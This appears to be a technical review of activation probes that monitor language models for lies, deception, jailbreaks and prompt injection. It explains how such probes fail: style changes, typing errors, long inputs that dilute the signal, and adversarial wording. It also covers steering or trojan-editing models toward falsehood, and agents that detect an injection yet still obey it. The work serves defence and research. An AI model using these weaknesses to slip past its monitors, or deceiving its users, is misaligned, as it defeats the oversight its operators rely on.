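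Kumar told four Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely, but 29% to 41% of their answers still contained the correct one. In the two models where he checked, the probe distinguished these failed lies from honest answers as well as it did successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. The probe seems to detect that the model has been told to lie, whether or not it does. Kumar notes that this could still be a kind of intent, but he thinks it more likely that the model simply recognizes the instruction.

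### Steering a model towards falsehood

The first exploit requires control of the activations or the weights, which an ordinary API customer does not have.

Marks and Tegmark provide the clearest evidence that shifting a model's activations along a truthfulness direction can change which statements it labels true. They had a model label statements about Spanish words TRUE or FALSE, and subtracted the direction from the activations for true statements or added it for false ones. They measured the effect as the change in the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, divided by the normal gap in that difference between true and false statements. For example, if the difference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and steering lowers the average for true statements to −0.2, the effect is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. An effect of 1 would mean that steering lowered the average for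 true statements to the normal average for false ones.

Steering LLaMA-2 13B with a mean-difference direction from statements about cities and their negations reached 0.97 from true to false and 0.85 from false to true. The direction from a logistic regression probe trained on the same statements reached only 0.52 and 0.33, although the probe classified about as accurately. The best direction for detection was not the best one for steering, as Sadeghi and Becker also found. A mean-difference direction from merely probable and improbable text made a poor truth probe but still reached 0.54 and 0.70, so some of the effect may come from something other than truth.

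Getting a model to write a convincing falsehood is harder than getting it to label a statement wrongly. *Rift* (2026) tested the harder task on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a direction that ran from honest answers to lies. The direction detected lies well, with an AUROC of 0.93 across different model architectures, but adding it did not make the model lie coherently about facts it knew. Subtracting it from a lying model restored the truth in none of eight cases. This is another case where a direction detects a behaviour well but does not control it. The result does not contradict Marks and Tegmark, because the model was small and the direction came from deception rather than factual truth.

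*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that subtracting a "knowledge" direction made a model deny knowing answers that it still gave when asked for them directly. The share of denials rose from 5% to 70%, and a larger subtraction produced denials on 17 of 20 questions. Random directions of the same size as the smaller subtraction raised the share by at most 10 percentage points. Adding the knowledge direction had no usable effect. The runs were small, but this behaviour is closer to lying than a wrong label is, because the model still had the answer.

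Even where steering works, it gives the person running the model little that an instruction would not. Kumar's instruction to answer falsely kept the correct answer out of 59% to 71% of replies. The danger is greater for people who use a model that someone else has altered, a threat that *Trojan Activation Attack* (2023) describes for both hosted and published models. Li and colleagues showed that building a steering vector into a model's bias terms removes the need for special software at run time. They published a LLaMA-2 model edited this way to be more truthful, but did not test an edit towards falsehood.

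If an edit made a downloaded model wrong about everything, a deployer who compared its accuracy with the original's would probably notice. A narrower edit could escape this check. In *The Geometry of Lies*, the denials became more frequent while answers to general-knowledge questions did not change.

### Wording an input so that a probe misreads it

The second exploit requires only the ability to supply text, although a private copy of the model and the probe makes it much easier to find effective wording. The attacker's aim depends on what the probe is for. Azaria and Mitchell proposed using their probe to mark or delete false sentences, so an attacker might want a false claim to score as true. If the probe is meant to detect deception, an attacker would want to make the model lie to its user without the probe flagging it.

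Truth probes misread some harmless text. In a handful of examples from Azaria and Mitchell, "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" scored 0.99 for truth, but "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" scored 0.05. Marks and Tegmark cite later work in which the same kind of probe failed on statements containing the word "not".

Training probes on more data may not fully solve this problem. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the surface form of true and false statements, for example by changing the word order, negating them or translating them into French and Spanish. For each of ten models, they trained new probes on each altered version, so that the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of text. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the text grew less like the models' ordinary training data, even for questions that the model answered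 correctly in their original form. The weakness therefore appears to lie partly in the model's activations, which retraining the probe does not change.

Neither Azaria and Mitchell nor Haller and colleagues searched for false statements that a probe would score as true, which are the errors an attacker needs. The probe errors they reported came from unusual wording. Neither study tested whether an attacker who controls only the text can reliably make a truth probe score false statements as true.

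### Deception probes under a change of style

In May 2026, Kumar published a broader test of deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. He trained each probe on one honest and one deceptive answer to each of 1,000 factual questions. He then asked for new answers in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic, and applied the same probes without retraining. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers, so he could test whether the probes separated the two within a single style.

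The scores are AUROCs, not detection rates.

| Model | No added style | Mean of eight styles | Lowest style | Highest style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.499 (pirate) | 0.820 (formal academic) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.542 (robotic) | 0.865 (Shakespearean) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.566 (sarcastic) | 0.672 (pirate) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 | 0.429 (robotic) | 0.544 (pirate) |

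Probe performance rises from 1B to 4B, then falls to about chance at 27B. Kumar suggests that larger models adopt a requested style more fully, which overwrites the surface cues the probes had learned. That fits the fall after 4B but doesn't explain the low score at 1B, where weak compliance with the style should have protected the probe.

Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the probes' training data for the 4B and 27B models and tested the new probes on the other four. The mean AUROC was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. Sarcasm remained the hardest unseen style, at about 0.93 in both. Comparison probes trained without styled answers scored 0.916 and 0.921 on the same four styles, so training on varied styles added about 0.06 in each model. The 27B probe had averaged 0.485 on these styles in the original test, but Kumar moved it from layer 27 to layer 34 between the two experiments.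 The change of layer probably accounts for most of its recovery, although Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse.

This recovery is compatible with the findings of Haller and colleagues, because the two kinds of probe detect different things. It may be easy to tell from a model's activations whether it was told to lie, whatever the style of the text, but harder to tell whether an oddly worded statement is true.

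Varied styles leave other gaps. In the 27B model, Kumar's original probe had an AUROC of 0.147 on a second dataset, in which the model's answers contradicted its estimated beliefs, so it ranked the honest answer as more deceptive in about 85% of pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found similar variety across 2,000 deception probes. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. System prompt design explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the training data or the layer.

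A probe with a high AUROC may still miss many deceptions at a practical threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect falsification by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. At the 1% rate, about four in five deceptive runs would have escaped detection without any attempt at disguise.

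### Why a change of style is not yet an attack

Kumar's test measures distribution shift. He chose the styles in advance, without using the probe's weights or scores, and put the style request in the system prompt, which the deployer normally controls. A user might request a style in the conversation, or an attacker might use a prompt injection to request both a style and a lie, but Kumar tested neither.

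The AUROC also cannot show whether the lies would have evaded the probe. Suppose a pirate voice raises the scores of honest and deceptive answers alike until all of them are above the threshold. The AUROC could then be 0.5 even though the probe flags every lie. The deployer would have a serious false alarm problem, but the attacker would have gained nothing. An attacker needs deceptive answers that score below the threshold and are still believable, and a lie in a pirate's voice may not persuade many readers.

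The style results give an attacker a starting point, and optimised attacks can be much more effective than a change of style. Kumar cites earlier work in which adversarial suffixes reduced the probes' detection rate to nearly zero.

### Losing a detector or losing a behaviour

Suppressing the refusal direction makes a model stop declining harmful requests, whereas misleading a truth or deception probe deprives the deployer of a detector. The damage from a misled probe depends on whether the model makes a false statement and whether another check catches it. This attack is also harder to notice. Anyone who reads the replies can see that a model has stopped refusing, but a probe that misses a lie gives the same result as it would if there were no lie.

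Steering towards falsehood removes truthful answering, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for removing refusal. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from 13 models and measured the effect on full replies. The strongest result for truthfulness concerns one-word labels in two LLaMA-2 models, and *Rift* found no usable effect on full answers.

An attacker who removes a model's refusals wants accurate help, while one who makes it give false answers gains only if someone else relies on them.

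## Training a probe to detect attacks

To detect attacks, developers usually train a dedicated probe instead of reusing a known refusal or truthfulness direction. They must decide what the labels describe, where the examples come from, which layers the probe reads, how to combine scores across tokens, and which mistakes to penalise in training. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

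### What the label describes

A label can describe the user's prompt, the model's reply or the whole exchange. A probe trained on prompt labels can stop a request before the model writes anything. Kramár and colleagues labelled prompts for Gemini, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did the same in Anthropic's 2025 experiments.

A prompt can look harmless even when the reply is harmful. In the attacks that beat Anthropic's earlier text classifiers, the pieces of a broken-up request often became recognisable only when the model reassembled them in its reply. Labelling only the replies can miss other attacks, because a reply in code may look harmless to a classifier that cannot see the prompt.

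Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore label the whole exchange. Their evidence for this choice comes from classifiers that read text, not activations. Attackers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against an older pair of classifiers that judged prompts and replies separately. They found 2 in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate, against a single classifier that judged each reply together with its prompt. The difference could be due to chance, since at the earlier rate attackers would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts.

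The training labels can mark a property other than harmfulness. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Such a conversation may be innocent, as when someone asks for medical advice, so a high-stakes probe selects conversations for closer checking but does not detect attacks by itself.

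### Where the examples come from

Developers rarely have enough real attacks to train on, so many generate examples with a language model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons and half harmless. Claude models wrote the prompts from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers then varied the prompts by translating them, putting them into cipher or inserting them into jailbreak templates.

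A probe trained only on plain requests can miss disguised ones. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined probes that read only the final token and were trained on undisguised harmful and harmless prompts. They caught 72.2% of jailbreaks in a Llama model, 86.9% in a Mistral model and 63.6% in OLMo3. The activations of the jailbreaks they missed had moved away from the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts in the plain examples. Making the probes sixteen times wider did not reliably help. The rate rose to 78.0% for Llama, barely changed for Mistral and fell to 55.7% for OLMo3.

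Synthetic data can also teach a probe the wrong cue. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too heavily on particular words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations and write several messages for each, in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial". GPT-4o rated the stakes of each remaining message from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those with middling or uncertain ratings.

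The probes were tested on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. Adding just 32 examples from the same sources as the test data to the training set clearly improved performance. The synthetic examples still helped when 256 examples from those sources were available. However, GPT-4o labelled and filtered the test data in the same way, so the tests left out ambiguous conversations, which a deployed probe would also have to classify.

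Choosing harmless examples takes as much care as choosing harmful ones, because a probe trained on cyberattacks and ordinary chat could succeed by flagging every mention of security. Kramár and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers carried out a well-known breach. Security experts selected and labelled these requests.

More training data does not always improve a probe. Tillman and Mossing found that probes on ChatGPT-4o improved substantially with more training examples, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who had a much larger dataset, saw no further gain after using about a quarter of it. Kramár and colleagues list only 3,175 examples in their training mixture, none of them long. Adding long inputs gave good results but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit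 in the training hardware's memory.

### Which layers to read

Studies differ on the best single layer. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about three quarters of the way through ChatGPT-4o. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by comparing layers on held-out parts of their training data, while Kramár and colleagues simply used the middle layer. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect probes, cites an earlier comparison that tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Layer 27 and the final layer, 31, were both about 82% accurate, and no layer was best on every dataset.

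The choice of layer may depend partly on how obvious the attacks are. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that early layers already separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The jailbreaks came from a public collection, and such prompts often have an unusual style that early layers could represent before the model has processed the user's intent. Separation in early layers is therefore weak evidence that a probe would recognise a harmful request in ordinary language.

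A developer can avoid choosing a single layer by using several. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) compared logistic regression on one layer with a combination of four layers for detecting injected instructions. The combination raised AUROC in five of six open models, including from 0.883 to 0.949 in one small Gemma model, and lowered it from 0.961 to 0.951 in the sixth. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that performance fell whenever they used fewer.

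Reading every layer makes the training data take up much more space. Kramár and colleagues save activations from the single layer they use to disk, so they can quickly try many probe designs on the same data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to rerun the language model during training than to store and reload activations from all its layers.

### How to combine the scores of many tokens

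A linear probe gives each token t a score sₜ = w·hₜ + b. To classify a whole input, the developer needs a pooling rule that turns the scores of its n tokens into one number. The simplest is the mean:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

An exponential moving average gives most weight to recent tokens. It starts at e₀ = 0 and updates after each token:

eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁

The constant α is between 0 and 1, and the final score is the highest value that eₜ reaches. (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues convert each score to a value between 0 and 1 before averaging.)

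An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It has one vector, q, that sets the weight of each token and another, v, that sets its score:

Σ exp(q·hₜ)(v·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hₜ)

Both sums run over all tokens. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a softmax probe, which is similar but weights each token by its own score.

The maximum rule takes the highest single sₜ. The maximum of rolling means first averages the scores in every run of m consecutive tokens, and then takes the highest average:

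maxₜ (sₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + … + sₜ) / m

Suppose a probe scores every harmless token at −2 and every token of a ten-token harmful passage at 6, and the operator flags any input with a pooled score above 0. If the passage appears in a 20-token input, the mean score is (10 × 6 − 10 × 2)/20 = 2, so the operator flags the input. If it appears in a 1,000-token input, the mean is (10 × 6 − 990 × 2)/1,000 = −1.92, so the operator doesn't flag it. Pooling by the maximum instead gives a score of 6 for both inputs, so the operator flags both.

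The table also shows the other rules, with α = 0.5 and m = 10. For the attention probe, v·h is again −2 or 6, and q·h is 0 for harmless tokens and 4 for harmful ones, so each harmful token gets about 55 times the weight of a harmless one. The last column shows a harmless input in which the probe mistakes one token for a harmful one.

| Pooling rule | Passage in 20 tokens | Passage in 1,000 tokens | Passage in 10,000 tokens | One mistaken token in 1,000 |
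|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | −1.92 | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| Attention | 5.86 | 0.84 | −1.59 | −1.59 |
| Exponential moving average | 5.99 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 2.00 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | −1.20 |

Attention delays the dilution but does not prevent it. It gives ten harmful tokens in 10,000 the same score as one harmless token mistakenly scored high in 1,000, because the score depends only on the proportion of high-scoring tokens. The maximum detects the passage at any length but also flags the mistake, and mistakes become more likely as inputs grow. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a high score, an input of 100 tokens would contain at least one mistake about 1% of the time, and an input of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time. In this example, only the maximum of rolling means detects the passage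 at every length without flagging the single mistake, although a longer run of mistakes would cause a false positive there too.

Experiments show both problems. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a mean probe performed worse than even their smallest text classifier. The probe beat the two smallest classifiers when they kept its trained weights but scored new prompts with an exponential moving average instead of the mean. When Kramár and colleagues tried the same change on Gemini, the weighted test error of a linear probe rose from 6.2% to 8.6%, largely because of false alarms on long harmless inputs.

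Some probes read only the last token instead of pooling. Tillman and Mossing found that this worked better than averaging the activations, which they had scaled to equal length, and better than taking the maximum of each number in h separately. Taking these separate maximums combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that no token produced, so this result is not evidence against taking the maximum of the scores. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images, also did better with the last token in three of four settings. On text, averaging the activations made it flag more than 80% of harmless inputs.

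McKenzie and colleagues got the opposite result. Their last-token probe consistently did poorly, while the attention, softmax and mean probes did best and differed little from each other. They suggest that judging the stakes of a conversation often requires context from all of it. The mean probe may also have done well because their inputs were rarely long enough to dilute the signal, but they did not test this.

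Asking the model a question after a passage can make the last token's activation more informative. Tillman and Mossing added a question to each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and read the activation just before the model would answer. This helped most when they had few training examples. In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a probe with such a question performed about as well as one using the moving average. But they estimate that processing the added text adds 3% to the model's normal computation, compared with an illustrative 0.1% for the moving average.

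### A loss for replies in progress

A probe that monitors replies has to detect harm before the reply is complete. But training labels apply to whole exchanges, so they don't show where the harm occurs. If a harmful exchange begins with a polite greeting, ordinary training penalises the probe for scoring the greeting as harmless. Harmless exchanges can begin with the same greeting, so the probe learns to give it an intermediate score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues designed their probe to avoid this.

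At each token, the probe joins the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector. A single set of weights turns this vector into a logit, a score that can be any number and corresponds to a probability of harm. A logit of 0 means a 50% probability, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Averaging the logits over a window of 16 tokens prevents one unusual token from triggering a flag by itself.

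The loss measures how wrong the probe is at each token. For a harmful exchange it is −log p, where p is the probability of harm given by the averaged logit zₜ, and for a harmless exchange it is −log(1 − p). The total loss is a weighted sum over tokens, and the weight of each token is

exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

where the sum covers all positions s in the exchange, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high logits.

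Suppose the averaged logits at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −3 and 3, because the harm appears only at the end. The losses at these points are 3.05, 3.05 and 0.05, with an unweighted mean of 2.05. The softmax weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995, which reduce the total loss to 0.06, so treating the opening as harmless adds little loss. If the probe treated the whole exchange as harmless, with a logit of −3 at all three points, the weights would be equal and the total loss would be 3.05.

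If the exchange is harmless, the same three logits end in a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 3.03, compared with 1.05 under equal weights. The heavier penalty suits a live service, where a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

The researchers replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average when they run the probe on new exchanges, so the server stores one number instead of sixteen. They did not try training with the moving average, so the probe's training does not quite match its use.

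The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The threshold let the probe flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats. When the probe used all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, and every version with fewer layers did worse. The probe beat the smaller of two text classifiers and nearly matched the larger, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

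The averaging and the softmax weights each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse, as did two other losses that focused on the highest probability the probe had given so far. These comparisons are good evidence about how to build a probe, but the 1.4% is weak evidence about the probe's security because the jailbreaks were static.

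### Searching for a better design

Kramár and colleagues looked for a probe design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Most of their probes pass each activation through a neural network with two layers of 100 units, then use several attention heads, each with its own q and v. In the MultiMax family, each head takes the maximum over tokens instead of a weighted average, and the probe adds up the results. The design they selected for further experiments computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeps the highest.

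Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same design can give different probes. The researchers trained each design with 100 random seeds. They measured test loss as a weighted average of error rates, in which wrongly flagging ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as missing attacks. They report a median loss of 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for the mean linear probe. Their detailed results instead list 0.027 as the lowest median and 0.025 as the loss of a run selected for its validation score, but the gap is about the same either way.

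Selecting the seed with the best validation score, instead of the median one, lowered the loss by 0.003 in the typical design and by 0.008 on average. Kramár and colleagues conclude that the choice of design matters more than the choice of seed, and describe the effect of design as over 13 times larger. That ratio is based on the gain in the typical design, but the ratio based on the average gain, about five, still supports their conclusion.

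The comparison probably overstates the weakness of linear probes. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on 12 public classification datasets with Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, but ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944 and their best designs reached 0.975. They attribute the poor result to training settings chosen for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. Some of the gap on Gemini may have the same cause, although averaging would still dilute a short passage even with better settings.

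The researchers also ran an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and closed roughly half the gap in test error between that probe and a perfect one. Both designs the researchers kept took maxima over tokens, much like the MultiMax probes they had designed themselves. The best designs from people and from AlphaEvolve did not differ significantly in performance, so the evidence favours rules that preserve the signal from short passages, but it does not show which of those rules is best.

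### What a probe costs and what it gives up

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. For a model with L layers and activations of d numbers, a probe on all layers needs 2Ld operations per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give a figure of 377,000 for Gemma 3 27B, which assumes 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or roughly 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

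The assumed 46 layers are probably too few, because the smaller Gemma 3 12B has 48. But even if the model had twice as many layers and twice the width, the probe would need about 1.5 million operations, about 5,000 times fewer than the classifier.

Attention probes still take little compute on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues show that the server only has to keep running totals of the two sums in the formula and add each new token's contribution to them, so it doesn't have to recompute the weights for earlier tokens.

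The saving in compute usually comes with some loss of accuracy. The moving-average and question probes of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues performed better than a text classifier that used about 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used about 9%. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues used about a millionth of the compute of monitors built from medium-sized language models and had similar AUROCs. But at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither kind of monitor is good enough to block users' requests alone, but that a probe can work as a first filter when a false alarm only leads to another check.

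### Probes for prompt injection

The instruction in a prompt injection may look harmless, and the problem is where it comes from. A request to translate a paragraph is normal from the user but should have no effect when it comes from a web page. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) therefore trained probes to detect whether outside text had introduced any new task, harmful or not. Their system, TaskTracker, compares the model's activations before and after the model reads the text.

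The system records the activation at the last token twice, once after the model has read only the user's request and again after it has also read the outside document, then subtracts the first from the second. The difference should reflect what the document changed, regardless of the user's request. To make the current task easier to read from the activations, the researchers also asked the model to list the instructions it was about to carry out, though they later found this might not be necessary.

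To make the training data, the researchers inserted tasks such as trivia questions and everyday instructions into paragraphs from a reading-comprehension dataset. They placed the tasks at the beginning, middle and end of the paragraphs, and used no jailbreaks or malicious instructions. The test data included jailbreaks and malicious instructions, along with new kinds of tasks and wording modelled on real prompt injections. Because an inserted task makes a paragraph longer, some tests used longer documents to check that the probe was not just measuring length.

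A linear classifier and a small neural network both reached AUROCs above 0.99 in six language models. These probes also outperformed two prompt-injection classifiers, Meta's open Prompt Guard and the commercial Prompt Shields. They succeeded on malicious instructions, which is encouraging because they had learned only from harmless ones.

The probe's score depended on how the model interpreted the text. Questions phrased as direct instructions scored higher than the same questions in the natural flow of a document. The score also fell sharply when the user warned the model that the document contained instructions to ignore. This should reduce false alarms on documents that merely quote instructions.

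Detecting injections is harder in agents, which may read many documents and tool results in one session. Earlier work reported near-perfect detection in such sessions. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) used the same training method on six agents and found that the probes relied partly on the position, length and formatting of the text. Relying on these cues can help a probe score well if injected text tends to appear at a certain step or makes a tool result unusually long, but an attacker can often choose both. The study also trained probes that do not use these cues, and measured the drawbacks of this change for a deployed monitor.

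A probe may also detect an injection that the agent then obeys. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes this as a gap between knowledge and action, where a model represents or even mentions the risk but still makes the unsafe tool call. The paper's defence uses the probe's score to decide when to make the model reason in writing about the risk before it acts.

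## Setting the threshold and testing on ordinary inputs

Once a probe is trained, the operator has to choose a threshold that suits how rare attacks are. The threshold also has to work on traffic that differs from the training data, such as very long inputs, messages full of typos and text from unfamiliar sources. Developers can check both before testing the probe against an attacker.

### Why AUROC is not enough

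Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its probe flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones. The probe then flags 90 harmful exchanges and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

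πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Half the flags in the example would be correct if the probe flagged only about one harmless exchange in 11,000 and still caught 90% of the harmful ones. Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what a flag does. If it blocks the reply, thousands of people lose a legitimate answer. If it only triggers a second check, the probe cuts the number of exchanges that need checking from a million to about 10,000.

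AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, and it can favour the wrong probe for a service that tolerates few false alarms. For example, a probe that scores 5% of harmless inputs above every harmful one and the other 95% below every harmful one would have an AUROC of 0.95, but it would catch no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. A probe that scores 90% of harmful inputs above every harmless one and the other 10% below every harmless one would have an AUROC of only 0.90, but it could catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms.

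### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates:

Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one dataset and wᵢ is its weight. The weight is 50 for false flags on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false flags on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The researchers accept some flags on these security questions but want almost none on ordinary prompts.

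They choose the threshold using only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so only the first two weights matter. Suppose one threshold flags 1% of ordinary prompts and misses 10% of attacks. Its weighted error is (50 × 1% + 5 × 10%)/55, or about 1.8%. A higher threshold that flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts and misses 30% of attacks has a weighted error of about 2.8%, so they would choose the lower threshold. In the service with a million exchanges, the higher threshold would avoid about 9,000 false alarms but miss 20 more attacks.

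Under these weights, 9,999 false alarms (1% of harmless exchanges) in the same service count as much as ten missed attacks (10% of harmful ones), so one missed attack counts as much as about a thousand false alarms. If attacks were ten times rarer, one missed attack would count as much as about ten thousand. An operator who borrows the weights therefore needs to check that they suit the expected rate of attacks.

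Weights can also change which design looks best. The test errors that Kramár and colleagues report for the mean linear probe (6.2%) and its moving-average version (8.6%) match their detailed error rates only if missed attacks are weighted by 2. With the stated weight of 5, the same rates give 12.3% for the mean and 8.5% for the moving average, which reverses the order. The design they selected for further experiments has a lower error than both under either weighting.

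### Long inputs

To test long inputs, Kramár and colleagues surrounded short requests with computer code. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or shortly before the end. The researchers discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the requests in them matched the probes' training data and would have made the test too easy.

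| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Selected design | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The six probes differ by about five percentage points on short attacks and by much more on long inputs. The mean linear probe and the plain attention probe dilute the signal and miss almost every long attack. The MultiMax probe catches every long attack but also flags most harmless inputs. The selected design, which takes the maximum over ten-token averages, largely avoids both problems without any long training examples.

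The table also shows why a developer has to report both missed attacks and false alarms. The MultiMax probe would look perfect if the developer reported only missed attacks, and so would the plain attention probe if the developer reported only false alarms.

The selected design's false positive rate of 1.23% is uncertain because it is based on only ten false alarms in 812 long harmless inputs. The true rate could plausibly be about half or twice as high. If a probe raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm.

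### Typing errors

Language models usually understand a message despite its typing errors. *Latent Undertow* compared replies to clean and mistyped prompts, and a model acting as judge rated the meaning as preserved in 94.6% of pairs. The activations changed far more than this suggests. Replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard rotated the activation at that token by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length stayed about the same. Rotating a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip a distance of 2R sin(θ/2), so a 50° rotation moves an activation by about 85% of its own length.

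Less than 15% of the shift remains about ten tokens after the error, so a probe that reads a single token is vulnerable mainly to errors just before that token. Many probes read the last token of the user's message.

The researchers tested such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using messages with an average of 3.3 small edits each, mostly near the end. The edits included a mistyped last word, a misplaced capital letter and a full stop in place of a question mark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 85.4% of malicious messages, down from 97.4% without the edits. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who checked only AUROC could easily have missed the problem.

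A more complex classifier, a small neural network that read the same token, lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the linear probe. Probes that combined information from the whole message lost at most half a point. When the researchers put an error in every second word, however, a network that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the linear probe on the last token and just under 4 for probes that used attention or a maximum. An average gives the damaged tokens as much weight as the rest, whereas attention and maximum rules can give more weight to tokens that the errors have affected less.

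*Latent Undertow* tested two ways to help the linear probe on the last token detect attacks with typing errors near the end of the message. Training on randomly mistyped examples raised detection of mistyped attacks from 85.4% to 93.8%. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and reading the activation at the end of that text, worked better because the effect of the errors has mostly faded by that point. With the added text, the probe caught 99.3% of clean attacks and 98.7% of mistyped ones. The server processes the added text on a separate branch and then discards it, so the model's reply doesn't change. The extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request, and between 71 and 135 milliseconds when the server processed 32 requests together.

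Lowering the threshold catches the missed attacks only by flagging more harmless messages as well, because the errors make some malicious messages score like harmless ones.

### Numerical variation

Even identical text can produce slightly different activations. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the batch size (the number of inputs a server processes together). The server may also use lower numerical precision than the developer used in training. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect with 768 probes on three open models by varying the batch size and precision.

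Probes that read the prompt were almost unaffected. Their accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. For probes that read the twentieth token of the model's reply, 2.8% of verdicts changed.

Most of that increase came from changes in the reply. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then diverges. In a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size gave 25% of replies a different twentieth token. The verdict changed for 0.15% of replies whose tokens matched at every position Khatri recorded, and for 12.9% of those whose tokens differed. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

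Comparing overall accuracy would have hidden many of these changes in verdict. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by only 0.31 points on average, because verdicts that went from wrong to right largely offset those that went from right to wrong. To find out whether a probe is stable, a developer has to compare its verdicts on each input.

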